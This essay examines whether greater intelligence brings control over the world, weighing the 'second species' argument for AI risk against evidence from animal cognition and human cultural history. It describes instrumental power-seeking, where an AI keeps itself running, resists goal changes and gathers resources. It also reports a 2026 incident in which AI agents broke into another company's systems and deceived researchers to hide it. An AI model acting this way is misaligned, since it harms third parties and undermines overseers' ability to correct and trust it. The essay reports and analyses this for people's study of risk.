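# What converts intelligence into control over the world

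## What is the argument that greater intelligence brings control?

Humans control far more of the Earth than any other animal. They farm much of its land, redirect its rivers and decide, often without meaning to, which other large species survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah, as examples of what this control can produce. Other intelligent animals have nothing comparable. Elephants and orangutans, which are among the most intelligent, now depend on people to leave them somewhere to live.

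Many people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) explain this contrast by human intelligence, and then extend the explanation to machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the result the gorilla problem. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it the second species argument. It has four steps:

1. Humans dominate the other species on Earth.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
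3. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans.
4. So such systems could dominate humans.

Few people dispute that humans dominate other species, though their control has limits. They have not managed to eradicate rats, for example. People disagree more about whether humans dominate because of their intelligence.

### Blunt and careful versions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the argument with few qualifications. Humans are weaker than many animals; a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound. But humans became the dominant species through their cognitive abilities, and tigers and gorillas now survive only if people let them. Hendrycks concludes that if humans build machines much more intelligent than themselves in every cognitive domain, humans may lose power as those animals did.

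Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whose research underlies today's AI, bases his argument on how few cases he knows of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he gave only one good example, a baby controlling its mother, and said that the gap in intelligence there is small and that it took a lot of evolution to make this control possible. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 Hinton was drawing on this example to propose that developers build AI with something like a mother's care for people. In the Nobel interview, he said that people who were sure all would be well and people who were sure machines would take over were equally crazy.

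Hinton's pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the familiar examples come from one comparison, between humans and other animals. Humans differ from other animals in many ways besides intelligence, including their hands, speech, tools, and very large societies, and a single comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of intelligence.

Carlsmith makes the argument more carefully, with an important qualification. He writes that human abilities to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate give people collectively the power to transform the world when employed "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit" and create. He calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight", although in 2022 he put the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at more than 10%. He points out that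 chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. He also notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many parts of the process that produces an AI system.

### What intelligence and power mean

Here, "intelligence" means a single mind's abilities to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, unless it is preceded by "collective". Carlsmith uses the term in much the same way and deliberately excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". He is right to exclude them, because if intelligence meant the ability to get what one wants, the claim that humans dominate because of their intelligence would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

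Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one chooses, even against resistance. Control over the world is power on a large scale. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the same distinction between capability and power from the sceptical side, in an essay on AI as "normal technology" that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They think that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has muddled the debate. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even if AI becomes very capable. One can doubt that forecast and still accept the distinction, because how much capability turns into power is an open question.

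### AI models, weights and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The best-known kind, the large language model, works mainly with text. A model's output depends on its weights, a huge collection of stored numbers. Engineers don't choose these numbers themselves but write a program that adjusts them little by little, over a vast quantity of examples, until the outputs come close to what the examples call for. Hinton stressed in the Nobel Prize interview that the finished system's structure came from the data, that nobody programmed it, and that nobody knows exactly how the system will work.

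An AI model's weights are a computer file. Whoever holds the file can copy it exactly, run as many copies as they have computers for, and train it further for their own purposes. Hendrycks contrasts this with human reproduction, which takes nine months and then about 20 years of parenting and schooling to produce an adult who shares only half of each parent's genome.

A model alone only returns an output. To make an AI agent, a developer places the model inside a program that supplies a goal and carries out the action the model selects, such as running a command or sending a message. The program then feeds back the result and requests the next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it, so an agent can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

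According to Hinton, nearly all leading researchers expect such systems to become more intelligent than people, though they disagree about when. In December 2024 he gave it about a 50% chance of happening within roughly four to 19 years. Fortune (2026) reported that he now expects it within his lifetime, and that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

The physical case for thinking that machines can pass the human level rests on differences in speed, size and power. Carlsmith notes that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock can tick about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals travel about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer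 can fill a warehouse. These comparisons don't measure intelligence directly, but they make it very unlikely that the human brain is at the upper limit of what is possible.

### Whose intelligence explains human dominance?

A group of people can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Hendrycks calls this collective intelligence, and even in his blunt version of the argument he says its products, including language, culture and the internet, helped humans become dominant. If "intelligence" includes collective intelligence and its products, it is hard to deny that humans dominate because of intelligence rather than physical strength.

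If "intelligence" means what one brain can do, the claim that greater intelligence brings control is doubtful. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace compares two imaginary people: Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an ordinary American of this century. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day's work, whereas Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from other continents. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. It came from Alice and everyone who lived between them. Similarly, Carlsmith says in a footnote that a single human with no help and no education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

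This matters because people who forecast machines "more intelligent than humans" often compare one system with one person. The usual argument then explains human dominance by collective intelligence but predicts machine dominance from individual intelligence, so its conclusion does not follow. Grace infers that a machine that was only as clever as a human, and had nothing else, should do about as well as Alice. She also notes that the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, was among them.

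The individual reading could still hold if there were a threshold below which extra intelligence brings a species almost no control and above which it brings a great deal. That would fit the chimpanzees and the mice. But it would also mean that being smarter than its rivals is not enough to give a species control, and we would have to find out what happens at the threshold.

Developers train AI systems on a large part of what humanity has written down, so these systems do not start in the Stone Age. Grace's best guess in the AI Impacts essay is that they will easily beat people at extracting information from that writing and at coordinating with one another, which would leave them in an even better position than the simple argument implies. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents can also form groups and use technology. Hendrycks writes that a human brain can keep up only around 100 to 200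 meaningful relationships, while AI systems might maintain thousands or even millions with each other. These forecasts all depend on something beyond the intelligence of a single system, so judging the argument requires looking at those other things too.

### Wanting power and being able to get it

People on both sides of this debate tend to run two questions together. Would a very intelligent AI system try to gain control? And if it tried, could it succeed? ("Try" and "want" need not imply feelings here. They mean that one can predict what the system does by supposing that it plans towards some outcome.)

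The best-known sceptical answer is that an intelligent system need not try to gain control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not provide the goals. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and in some social species, including ours, intelligence also helped individuals to win rank and reproduce. Because of that history, people link intelligence with dominance, though the two need not go together. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this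 view they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

The main reply accepts nearly all of this but holds that a system needs no drive to dominate in order to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Power-seeking here means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action, whatever the final goal. Carlsmith, following earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, lists the forms it might take. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist, stops others from changing that goal, improves its own abilities, or acquires better technology and more resources. Hinton gave a short version of the reply in a September 2026 interview, reported in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that an AI much smarter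 than people will often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

In one small experimental illustration, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, in an environment with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to control the objects, and the hiders even locked away ramps that were useful only to the seekers. Carlsmith, who recounts the result, concedes that the setting was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the players did, and the designers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

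Hendrycks disputes another sceptical claim, that AI is not subject to natural selection. Companies and armies keep and copy the systems that perform best and drop the others. If systems that hold on to their position and bend rules perform better, competition may favour those traits in machines as it did in animals, even though no developer wanted them.

Recent events have not resolved the disagreement. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such agents had done exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which developers test AI. Hinton, in the interview that Ma describes, drew attention to how the agents worked together and deceived researchers to hide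 what they had done. LeCun's account is awkward for his own side. If the agents were only carrying out an assignment, they needed no appetite for dominance to break into another company's computers, which is what defenders of the reply would expect.

This reply gives a system only some reason to seek power, which other considerations may outweigh. Grace points out in the AI Impacts essay that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources for better chess. Large schemes help only an agent whose goals lie far enough in the future. Carlsmith also limits his claim to systems that plan, understand what gaining power would do for them, and have goals their designers did not intend.

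Whether an AI system could get power would matter even if Zador and LeCun were wholly right about drives, because people can supply the ambition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human intentions. An AI system's capacity to gain control bears on both. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also expects progress to come gradually, field by field, with no sudden arrival of an all-powerful system. But his claim that AI is "not clever enough" assumes that a lack of intelligence is what keeps it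 from gaining control. What follows examines that assumption and leaves motives aside.

### Four things besides intelligence

One candidate is cumulative culture, the knowledge and practices that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could have invented them alone. Bob's drinks and electronics come from it, and many researchers think it explains more of human success than individual reasoning does.

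Manipulators are the body parts or machines a mind can use to grasp, move and reshape things. A whale could be very intelligent and still be unable to tie a knot, because it has no hands.

The number of minds that can learn from one another may matter too. A larger group has more people who might come up with an improvement and more who will remember it.

Institutions, such as law, property, firms and states, are shared and enforced sets of rules that coordinate many people and determine who may do what. Grace notes in the AI Impacts essay that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, an audience, citizenship or the presidency, and that humans may choose to grant AI systems very little such standing.

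## Do cleverer animals have more control over their surroundings?

If intelligence by itself brought control, the cleverer non-human species should have more control over their surroundings. Chimpanzees should have little to fear from leopards, and elephants should shape the land more than termites do. Testing this requires ranking species by intelligence and by control, and both rankings are hard to draw up.

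### Brain size and neuron counts

The simplest measure of an animal's intelligence is the weight of its brain. Sperm whales rank first by this measure, at 8 kg or more, and African elephants (4.6 kg) rank far ahead of humans (about 1.5 kg). But bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, so biologists often use the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. In the best-known version, the expected brain weight in grams is 0.12 times the body weight in grams raised to the power of two-thirds. A five-tonne elephant should have a brain of about 3.5 kg, so its quotient is 1.3, compared with 7 or 8 for humans.

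This measure also ranks some animals oddly. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) points out that the elephant's score of 1.3 puts it level with the walrus, the camel and the squirrel, which does not fit how elephants behave. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes are more flexible and do better on cognitive tasks.

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues prefer to count neurons, the cells that process information. They grind brain tissue in detergent into a soup of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count those in small samples. The table gives the counts for four species. The chimpanzee's whole-brain count is a rough estimate, and the elephant counts come from a single animal.

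| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37.2 billion (disputed) |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra cerebellar neurons serve the trunk or the elephant's very low-pitched calls. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, humans have about three times as many neurons as the elephant. Chimpanzees also have slightly more cortical neurons than the elephant, although their brains weigh a tenth as much.

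The pilot whale would not fit this ranking. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They used stereology, counting cells inside small frames placed at random on thin slices of brain and then scaling up. They counted about 198 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. Their total was almost twice the human figure from the same kind of count, and they concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

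Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think such counts are far too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale with the soup method, compared with an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion from stereology. They argue that the frames in the whale studies were so small that many would have contained no neurons. For the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the long-finned one, they predict about 3 billion.

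Their criticism is fair, but it may not fully explain the high estimates. Sparse sampling normally makes an estimate noisy, and it is less clear why it would make one ten times too high, especially when the estimates for all ten whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. A count from the critics' own side also complicates their case. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026), Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 dissertation used the soup method and reported 11.8 billion cortical neurons in a short-finned pilot whale. The 2025 paper's table gives only the prediction for that species. If 11.8 billion is right, pilot whales have fewer cortical neurons than humans but well over one and a half times as many as chimpanzees.

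Even a correct neuron count doesn't capture differences between neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer points of connection than a giraffe's, and that they contain a protein involved in producing heat, so some of their energy may go into keeping the brain warm. Counts also vary widely between individuals. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons in humans, with some people having twice as many as others. A species figure based on one animal therefore needs a wide margin of error.

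### What animals can do in tests

Experiments test what an animal can do, which is closer to what "intelligence" means. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, taught bonobos and orangutans to get food with a tool. Some of the apes later took the right tool with them and brought it back the next morning, after 14 hours.

Crows solve problems remarkably well for their size. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern and colleagues (2018) put food out of reach of eight crows and gave them short pieces that could fit together. Four joined two pieces to make a longer tool without training, and one went on to make tools of three and four pieces. In another common test, food lies inside a clear tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of grabbing at the food through the plastic. Ravens, whose brains weigh around 15 grams, do this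 about as reliably as chimpanzees.

Dolphins can follow simple grammar. *Comprehension of sentences by bottlenosed dolphins* (Herman, Richards and Wolz, 1984) describes two dolphins that were taught an artificial language in which word order determined which object to take to which. The dolphins correctly carried out instructions that combined the words in new ways. Octopuses, which are more closely related to snails than to dolphins, can open jars. *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (Finn, Tregenza and Norman, 2009) describes octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assembled them into a shelter.

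Intelligence tests can mislead as badly as brain measurements. For years experimenters offered elephants sticks for reaching food, and the elephants ignored them. Foerder and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, suggested that holding a stick gets in the way of the trunk tip, which an elephant uses to find food by smell and touch. They gave a young elephant called Kandula a large plastic cube instead, and he rolled it under some hanging fruit and stood on it.

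The different measures can also disagree about the same animal. In *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave latched boxes of food to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. About a third of the animals opened the box, and species with large brains for their bodies did better. Bears did best, succeeding almost 70% of the time. But a brown bear's cortex has roughly the same number of neurons as a cat's, some 250 million, despite being about ten times the size, according to *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles of the brain* (Science News Explores).

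There is no agreed ranking of animals by intelligence, but hardly anyone would call a leopard cleverer than a chimpanzee, or a gnat cleverer than an elephant. These rough comparisons are enough to test whether cleverer animals have more control over their surroundings.

### How to measure an animal's control

One possible measure of control is biomass, the total weight of a species or group. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that humans make up 36% of the biomass of all mammals, livestock 60% and wild mammals 4%. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) revised the wild share, which includes all wild apes, elephants, whales and dolphins, to a little under 6%.

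The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in 1850 wild mammals still weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. Human brains have not changed much since then, so something else must account for most of the shift.

Biomass is a poor measure of power, though. Cattle outweigh people in total, but people decide what happens to the cattle. Population has the same flaw. There are perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and more than eight billion people, but over 20 billion chickens. Range is no better, since killer whales live in every ocean and brown rats live on every continent except Antarctica. All three measure how much a species has multiplied or spread, and it may have done so because another species wanted it to.

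How much an animal reshapes its habitat and how well it avoids being eaten come closer to measuring power, the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, though neither captures choice very well.

### Ants, termites and beavers

Some animals with tiny brains do extremely well. *A vast 4,000-year-old spatial pattern of termite mounds* (Martin et al., 2018) describes about 200 million mounds in north-eastern Brazil, each around 2.5 metres high, spread over an area the size of Great Britain. Termites dug out some ten cubic kilometres of earth to make them. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, yet ants together weigh more than all wild birds and wild mammals combined, according to *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022). Leafcutter ants farm fungus on chopped leaves in underground chambers.

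The ants manage this because a colony can solve problems that no ant in it understands. Goss and colleagues (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave a colony two bridges to its food, one longer than the other. Ants leave scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. Those that happened to take the short bridge came back sooner, so scent built up there faster and more ants followed it. Soon nearly all of them were using the short bridge, though no ant had compared the two.

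Beavers work in families and have brains about a tenth the weight of a chimpanzee's. *Expanding beaver pond distribution in Arctic Alaska, 1949 to 2019* (Tape et al., 2022) reports more than 11,000 beaver ponds in aerial and satellite images, roughly double the number about 20 years earlier. Much of their building skill seems to be inborn. When the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, captive beavers piled sticks on it.

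That experiment also shows why beavers lack power in the full sense. A beaver can flood a valley, but if the sound of water triggers its building, it can hardly decide to drain the valley instead. Termites and ants are just as limited to a few projects. Animals clearly don't need to be clever individually to have large effects on the world, but turning the same labour to new ends probably requires intelligence somewhere, and this is the best argument that intelligence has a special role in power.

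Clever animals do reshape their habitats, but mostly by means other than cleverness. *Landscape-scale effects of herbivores on treefall in African savannas* (Asner and Levick, 2012) tracked tens of thousands of trees in South Africa's Kruger National Park and found that they fell about six times as often where elephants and other large plant-eaters could reach them as where fences kept the animals out. Grace therefore goes too far in the AI Impacts essay in saying that elephants have no obviously greater control over the environment than gnats. But an elephant fells a tree with its weight, usually to eat it, and a much duller animal of the same size could do the same. Grace is right that elephants have not in any sense defeated gnats, since an elephant cannot get rid of them. People haven't got rid of biting insects either, and mosquitoes still spread the malaria that kills around 600,000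 people a year.

### Chimpanzees do not rule leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, applies this kind of comparison to the argument about AI. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, who had used the gap between humans and chimpanzees to suggest what a more intelligent machine could do to people. The post, whose author disclaims any expertise in animals, accepts that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and dominate them completely, but points out that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet these predators kill them quite often.

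Chimpanzees have far more cortical neurons than lions, but lions sometimes eat them. A golden retriever has 623 million cortical neurons, by a count described in Science News Explores. A lion has fewer than that, and a chimpanzee has roughly ten times as many as the retriever. Researchers in Tanzania have found chimpanzee remains in lion dung. Leopards kill chimpanzees too. *The effects of leopard predation on grouping patterns in forest chimpanzees* (Boesch, 1991) estimated that a chimpanzee in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast faced a leopard attack about once every three years, and that leopards killed roughly one chimpanzee in 18 each year. Groups of chimpanzees sometimes mob leopards and drive them off.

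The author knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals wipe out the less clever ones that threaten them, or in which the cleverest animal in a place controls everything else there. So the author proposes that some difference in kind between humans and other animals acts as a threshold, and that species above it beat those below it. A second threshold might separate humans from future AI, but the author calls that "a genuinely open question" and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

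Readers of the post disagreed about the threshold. One suggested the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with, and thought a big brain might not be worth having below that point. Another suggested shelter and stored food, with weapons coming later. Several favoured the accumulation of knowledge over generations. These proposals all fit the facts equally well, because humans are the only living species to have crossed the threshold and they meet every proposed criterion.

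Another reader gave a reason why the cleverer animal might not win even a direct contest. In the Hawk–Dove game, a model that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals meet over a prize worth V. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, one wins V and the other loses C through injury. If C is larger than V, neither type takes over, and the population settles with a fraction V/C of hawks. If V is 2 and C is 10, for example, one animal in five is a hawk. A rival that knows it is facing a hawk does best to back down, however clever it is. An animal too stupid to do anything except fight can therefore take the prize from one that has correctly worked out the odds. The model leaves out weapons, traps and planning, which might let a much cleverer animal avoid a fair fight, so it applies better to chimpanzees and leopards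 than to people and leopards.

The leopards show that the cleverer species doesn't always win. Intelligence may still give an animal some advantage, which teeth, numbers or surprise can outweigh. If so, the advantage should be statistically detectable across many species.

### Brain size and success in new places

There is such a trace, and the best evidence for it comes from animals that people have moved. Over the centuries, settlers and hunters released birds outside their native range, and historians and naturalists recorded which ones survived. These releases are close to an experiment because the birds suddenly faced unfamiliar food, enemies and weather.

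*Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) used records of more than 600 such introductions around the world to test whether species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to form lasting populations. They were. Ornithologists had also reported these species doing new things in the wild more often, such as eating an unfamiliar food or finding a new way to get at a familiar one. The results suggested that this ability to innovate was how larger brains helped. *Brain size predicts the success of mammal species introduced into novel environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) found a similar pattern in mammals.

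Later work ties the result more closely to neurons. In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds*, Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and found that those with more neurons in the part of the brain corresponding to the cortex innovated more.

This is real evidence that intelligence helps an animal cope with new surroundings, but the effect has limits. Drake (2007) found no link between brain size and whether introduced fish became established, in *Parental investment and fecundity, but not brain size, are associated with establishment success in introduced fishes*. Success also depends heavily on how many animals people release. Five of the species on a well-known list of 100 of the world's worst invaders, compiled for the International Union for Conservation of Nature, are ants.

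Big brains also take a long time to grow, so the animals that have them tend to breed slowly. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 species and found that, for a given body size, larger brains went with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which made species more vulnerable to extinction. They found no direct benefit from larger brains to offset this. People are now the main danger to many mammals, and intelligence short of the human level doesn't seem to have protected them.

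Establishing a population in a place is also far short of controlling it. A starling that learns to eat from rubbish bins has adapted to a city, but it has no influence over how the city develops. The bird studies are evidence that more intelligence brings somewhat better survival, but not that further increases in intelligence would eventually enable a species to build a city.

### How far can comparison between species go?

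A firmer conclusion is hard to draw because related species resemble each other through shared inheritance, so chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans are nearer to one case than to four. Sol and other researchers can correct for this when they have hundreds of species to compare, but they can't do so for global dominance, which has only one example. Neanderthals, extinct relatives of modern humans, provide a little evidence against a threshold in brain size alone. Their brains were as large as ours, yet they lived in small, scattered groups for hundreds of thousands of years before they disappeared. However, they are too closely related to us to count as an independent case.

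Habitat is another problem, since a whale or an octopus might have little control over its surroundings because of the sea and its own body, however clever it is. Humans are also extreme in several ways besides their brains, so many different explanations fit the human case equally well.

The comparison puts some of the burden of proof on anyone who thinks intelligence brings control at every level. They have to explain why leopards eat chimpanzees, and why termites have moved more earth than any ape except humans. If intelligence brings control only above some threshold, that explains both, but we lose the steady rule that would have let us predict what happens above the human level. Human history is close to a test of what lies at the threshold, because the brain stayed roughly constant while other things changed.

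## Does human power come from individual reasoning or from accumulated culture?

*Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain about as large as ours. Until roughly 12,000 years ago everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and nobody had anything like the control that people have now. Researchers have two main explanations of how such an animal came to spread over the planet and build cities. The "cognitive niche" explanation credits individuals' reasoning, helped by language and cooperation. The "cultural niche" explanation credits what people learn from one another and so inherit from earlier generations. (In biology, a niche is roughly an organism's way of making a living among the other organisms around it.)

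### The cognitive niche

John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987. *Forever Fresh…from the archives*, published by Tooby's research centre, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, sums up the idea as improvised "surprise attacks" that get round the defences of plants and animals. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Plants defend themselves with poisons, and animals with speed, stealth or armour. Most animals get past these defences only by evolving better weapons or livers that can handle more poison, which takes many generations. A person who reasons about cause and effect can invent a trap within a lifetime, much faster than the prey can evolve a defence against it.

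Pinker thinks this way of life rests on technical know-how, cooperation with non-relatives, and grammatical language, and that each makes the others more valuable. For example, telling someone how to catch a fish takes a few seconds, and the teller keeps the knowledge, so know-how is easy to trade.

Pinker's main illustration is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They fill it with smoke from burning termite nest, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without success, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking underground, dug at that spot and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning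 and improvised the rest, but he doesn't say which parts they had inherited.

### The cultural niche

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich set out the rival view in *The cultural niche* (2011). They accept that people may be cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out, in one lifetime, everything a person needs to know to survive in even a single habitat. Henrich later wrote a book about this, *The Secret of Our Success*, and in a 2016 lecture with the same title he said more bluntly, "It's not our intelligence."

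Henrich's alternative starts with a newcomer, such as a child or a migrant, who has to find out what is safe to eat. Testing every plant is slow and dangerous, so it is better to copy other people, especially those who are older, healthy, successful or respected. Practices vary a little from person to person, and because learners prefer to copy those who are doing well, the more useful variants tend to spread. This can happen even if neither the teacher nor the learner knows which part of the practice makes it useful. One of his examples is cooking maize with an alkali such as lime or ash, which releases a vitamin that maize-eaters would otherwise lack. Cooks were doing this long before anyone knew that vitamins existed.

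Henrich also thinks culture has changed human bodies. He told Harvard Magazine that people have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size because cooking does part of the digestion. He similarly explains the growth of the brain as a response to the growing amount of culture there was to learn.

### Where the predictions differ

If human power comes mainly from individual reasoning, capable adults in an unfamiliar environment should usually be able to work out how to live there. People should mostly understand why their techniques work, and humans should outdo apes at reasoning about physical objects as well as at dealing with each other. If human power comes mainly from inherited culture, newcomers should fail where local people thrive, and people should depend on methods they can't explain. Children should also surpass apes at learning from others before they surpass them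 at other skills. Small groups that lose contact with their neighbours may even lose techniques, as Henrich argues the Tasmanians did.

Pinker proposes testing his theory with genetic evidence. It predicts that natural selection favoured many genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour, and he cites early evidence for a few, including FOXP2, a gene involved in speech. But Henrich expects such genes too, because he thinks culture gave an advantage to people who were better at learning it. The test therefore can't decide between Pinker and Henrich, though finding such genes would count against the view that culture needed no special adaptations in the brain.

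### Apes against two-year-olds

A comparison of apes with young children is more useful. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years from starting school. They should have outperformed the apes on all the tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans are specialised for culture.

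| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| – locating a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| – fetching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| – copying a solution that someone demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The averages fit the cultural prediction closely, and Herrmann and colleagues concluded that general intelligence did not set the children apart. But much of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from the copying task, which had only three trials yet makes up a third of the social score. Without it, their lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The average physical scores were equal, but the children did better on all three tasks that required judging causes before acting, while the chimpanzees did far better at using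 a stick. So the children were already ahead in something like the ability that Pinker emphasises. Herrmann and her colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The test also compared chimpanzees who were ten years old on average with two-year-old children, who had most of their mental development ahead of them. Henrich points out in his lecture that humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, and apes don't. He attributes much of the improvement to culture, which gives us number systems, tens of thousands of words, and ideas such as the wheel and the lever. Brain growth must account for some of it, though, and we can't learn how much from a test of two-year-olds. The test wasn't wholly neutral either, since humans designed and ran it, although the researchers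 found no sign that this explained the apes' low social scores.

### Explorers who could not feed themselves

Henrich's most vivid evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places where other people lived comfortably. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find a sea route through the Arctic. It had fuel, a well-stocked library, and enough food for years, according to John Kay's (2018) review of *The Secret of Our Success*. Ice trapped the expedition, and more than a hundred men died in a region where native peoples had lived for thousands of years.

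Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and ran out of food on the way back. They and their companion John King were stuck at Cooper's Creek, unable to carry enough water to cross the desert. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts that the local Yandruwandha people were doing well there and gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then tried to live on nardoo, but it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to Henrich, local people removed the danger by grinding, leaching and heating it. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because local people helped him.

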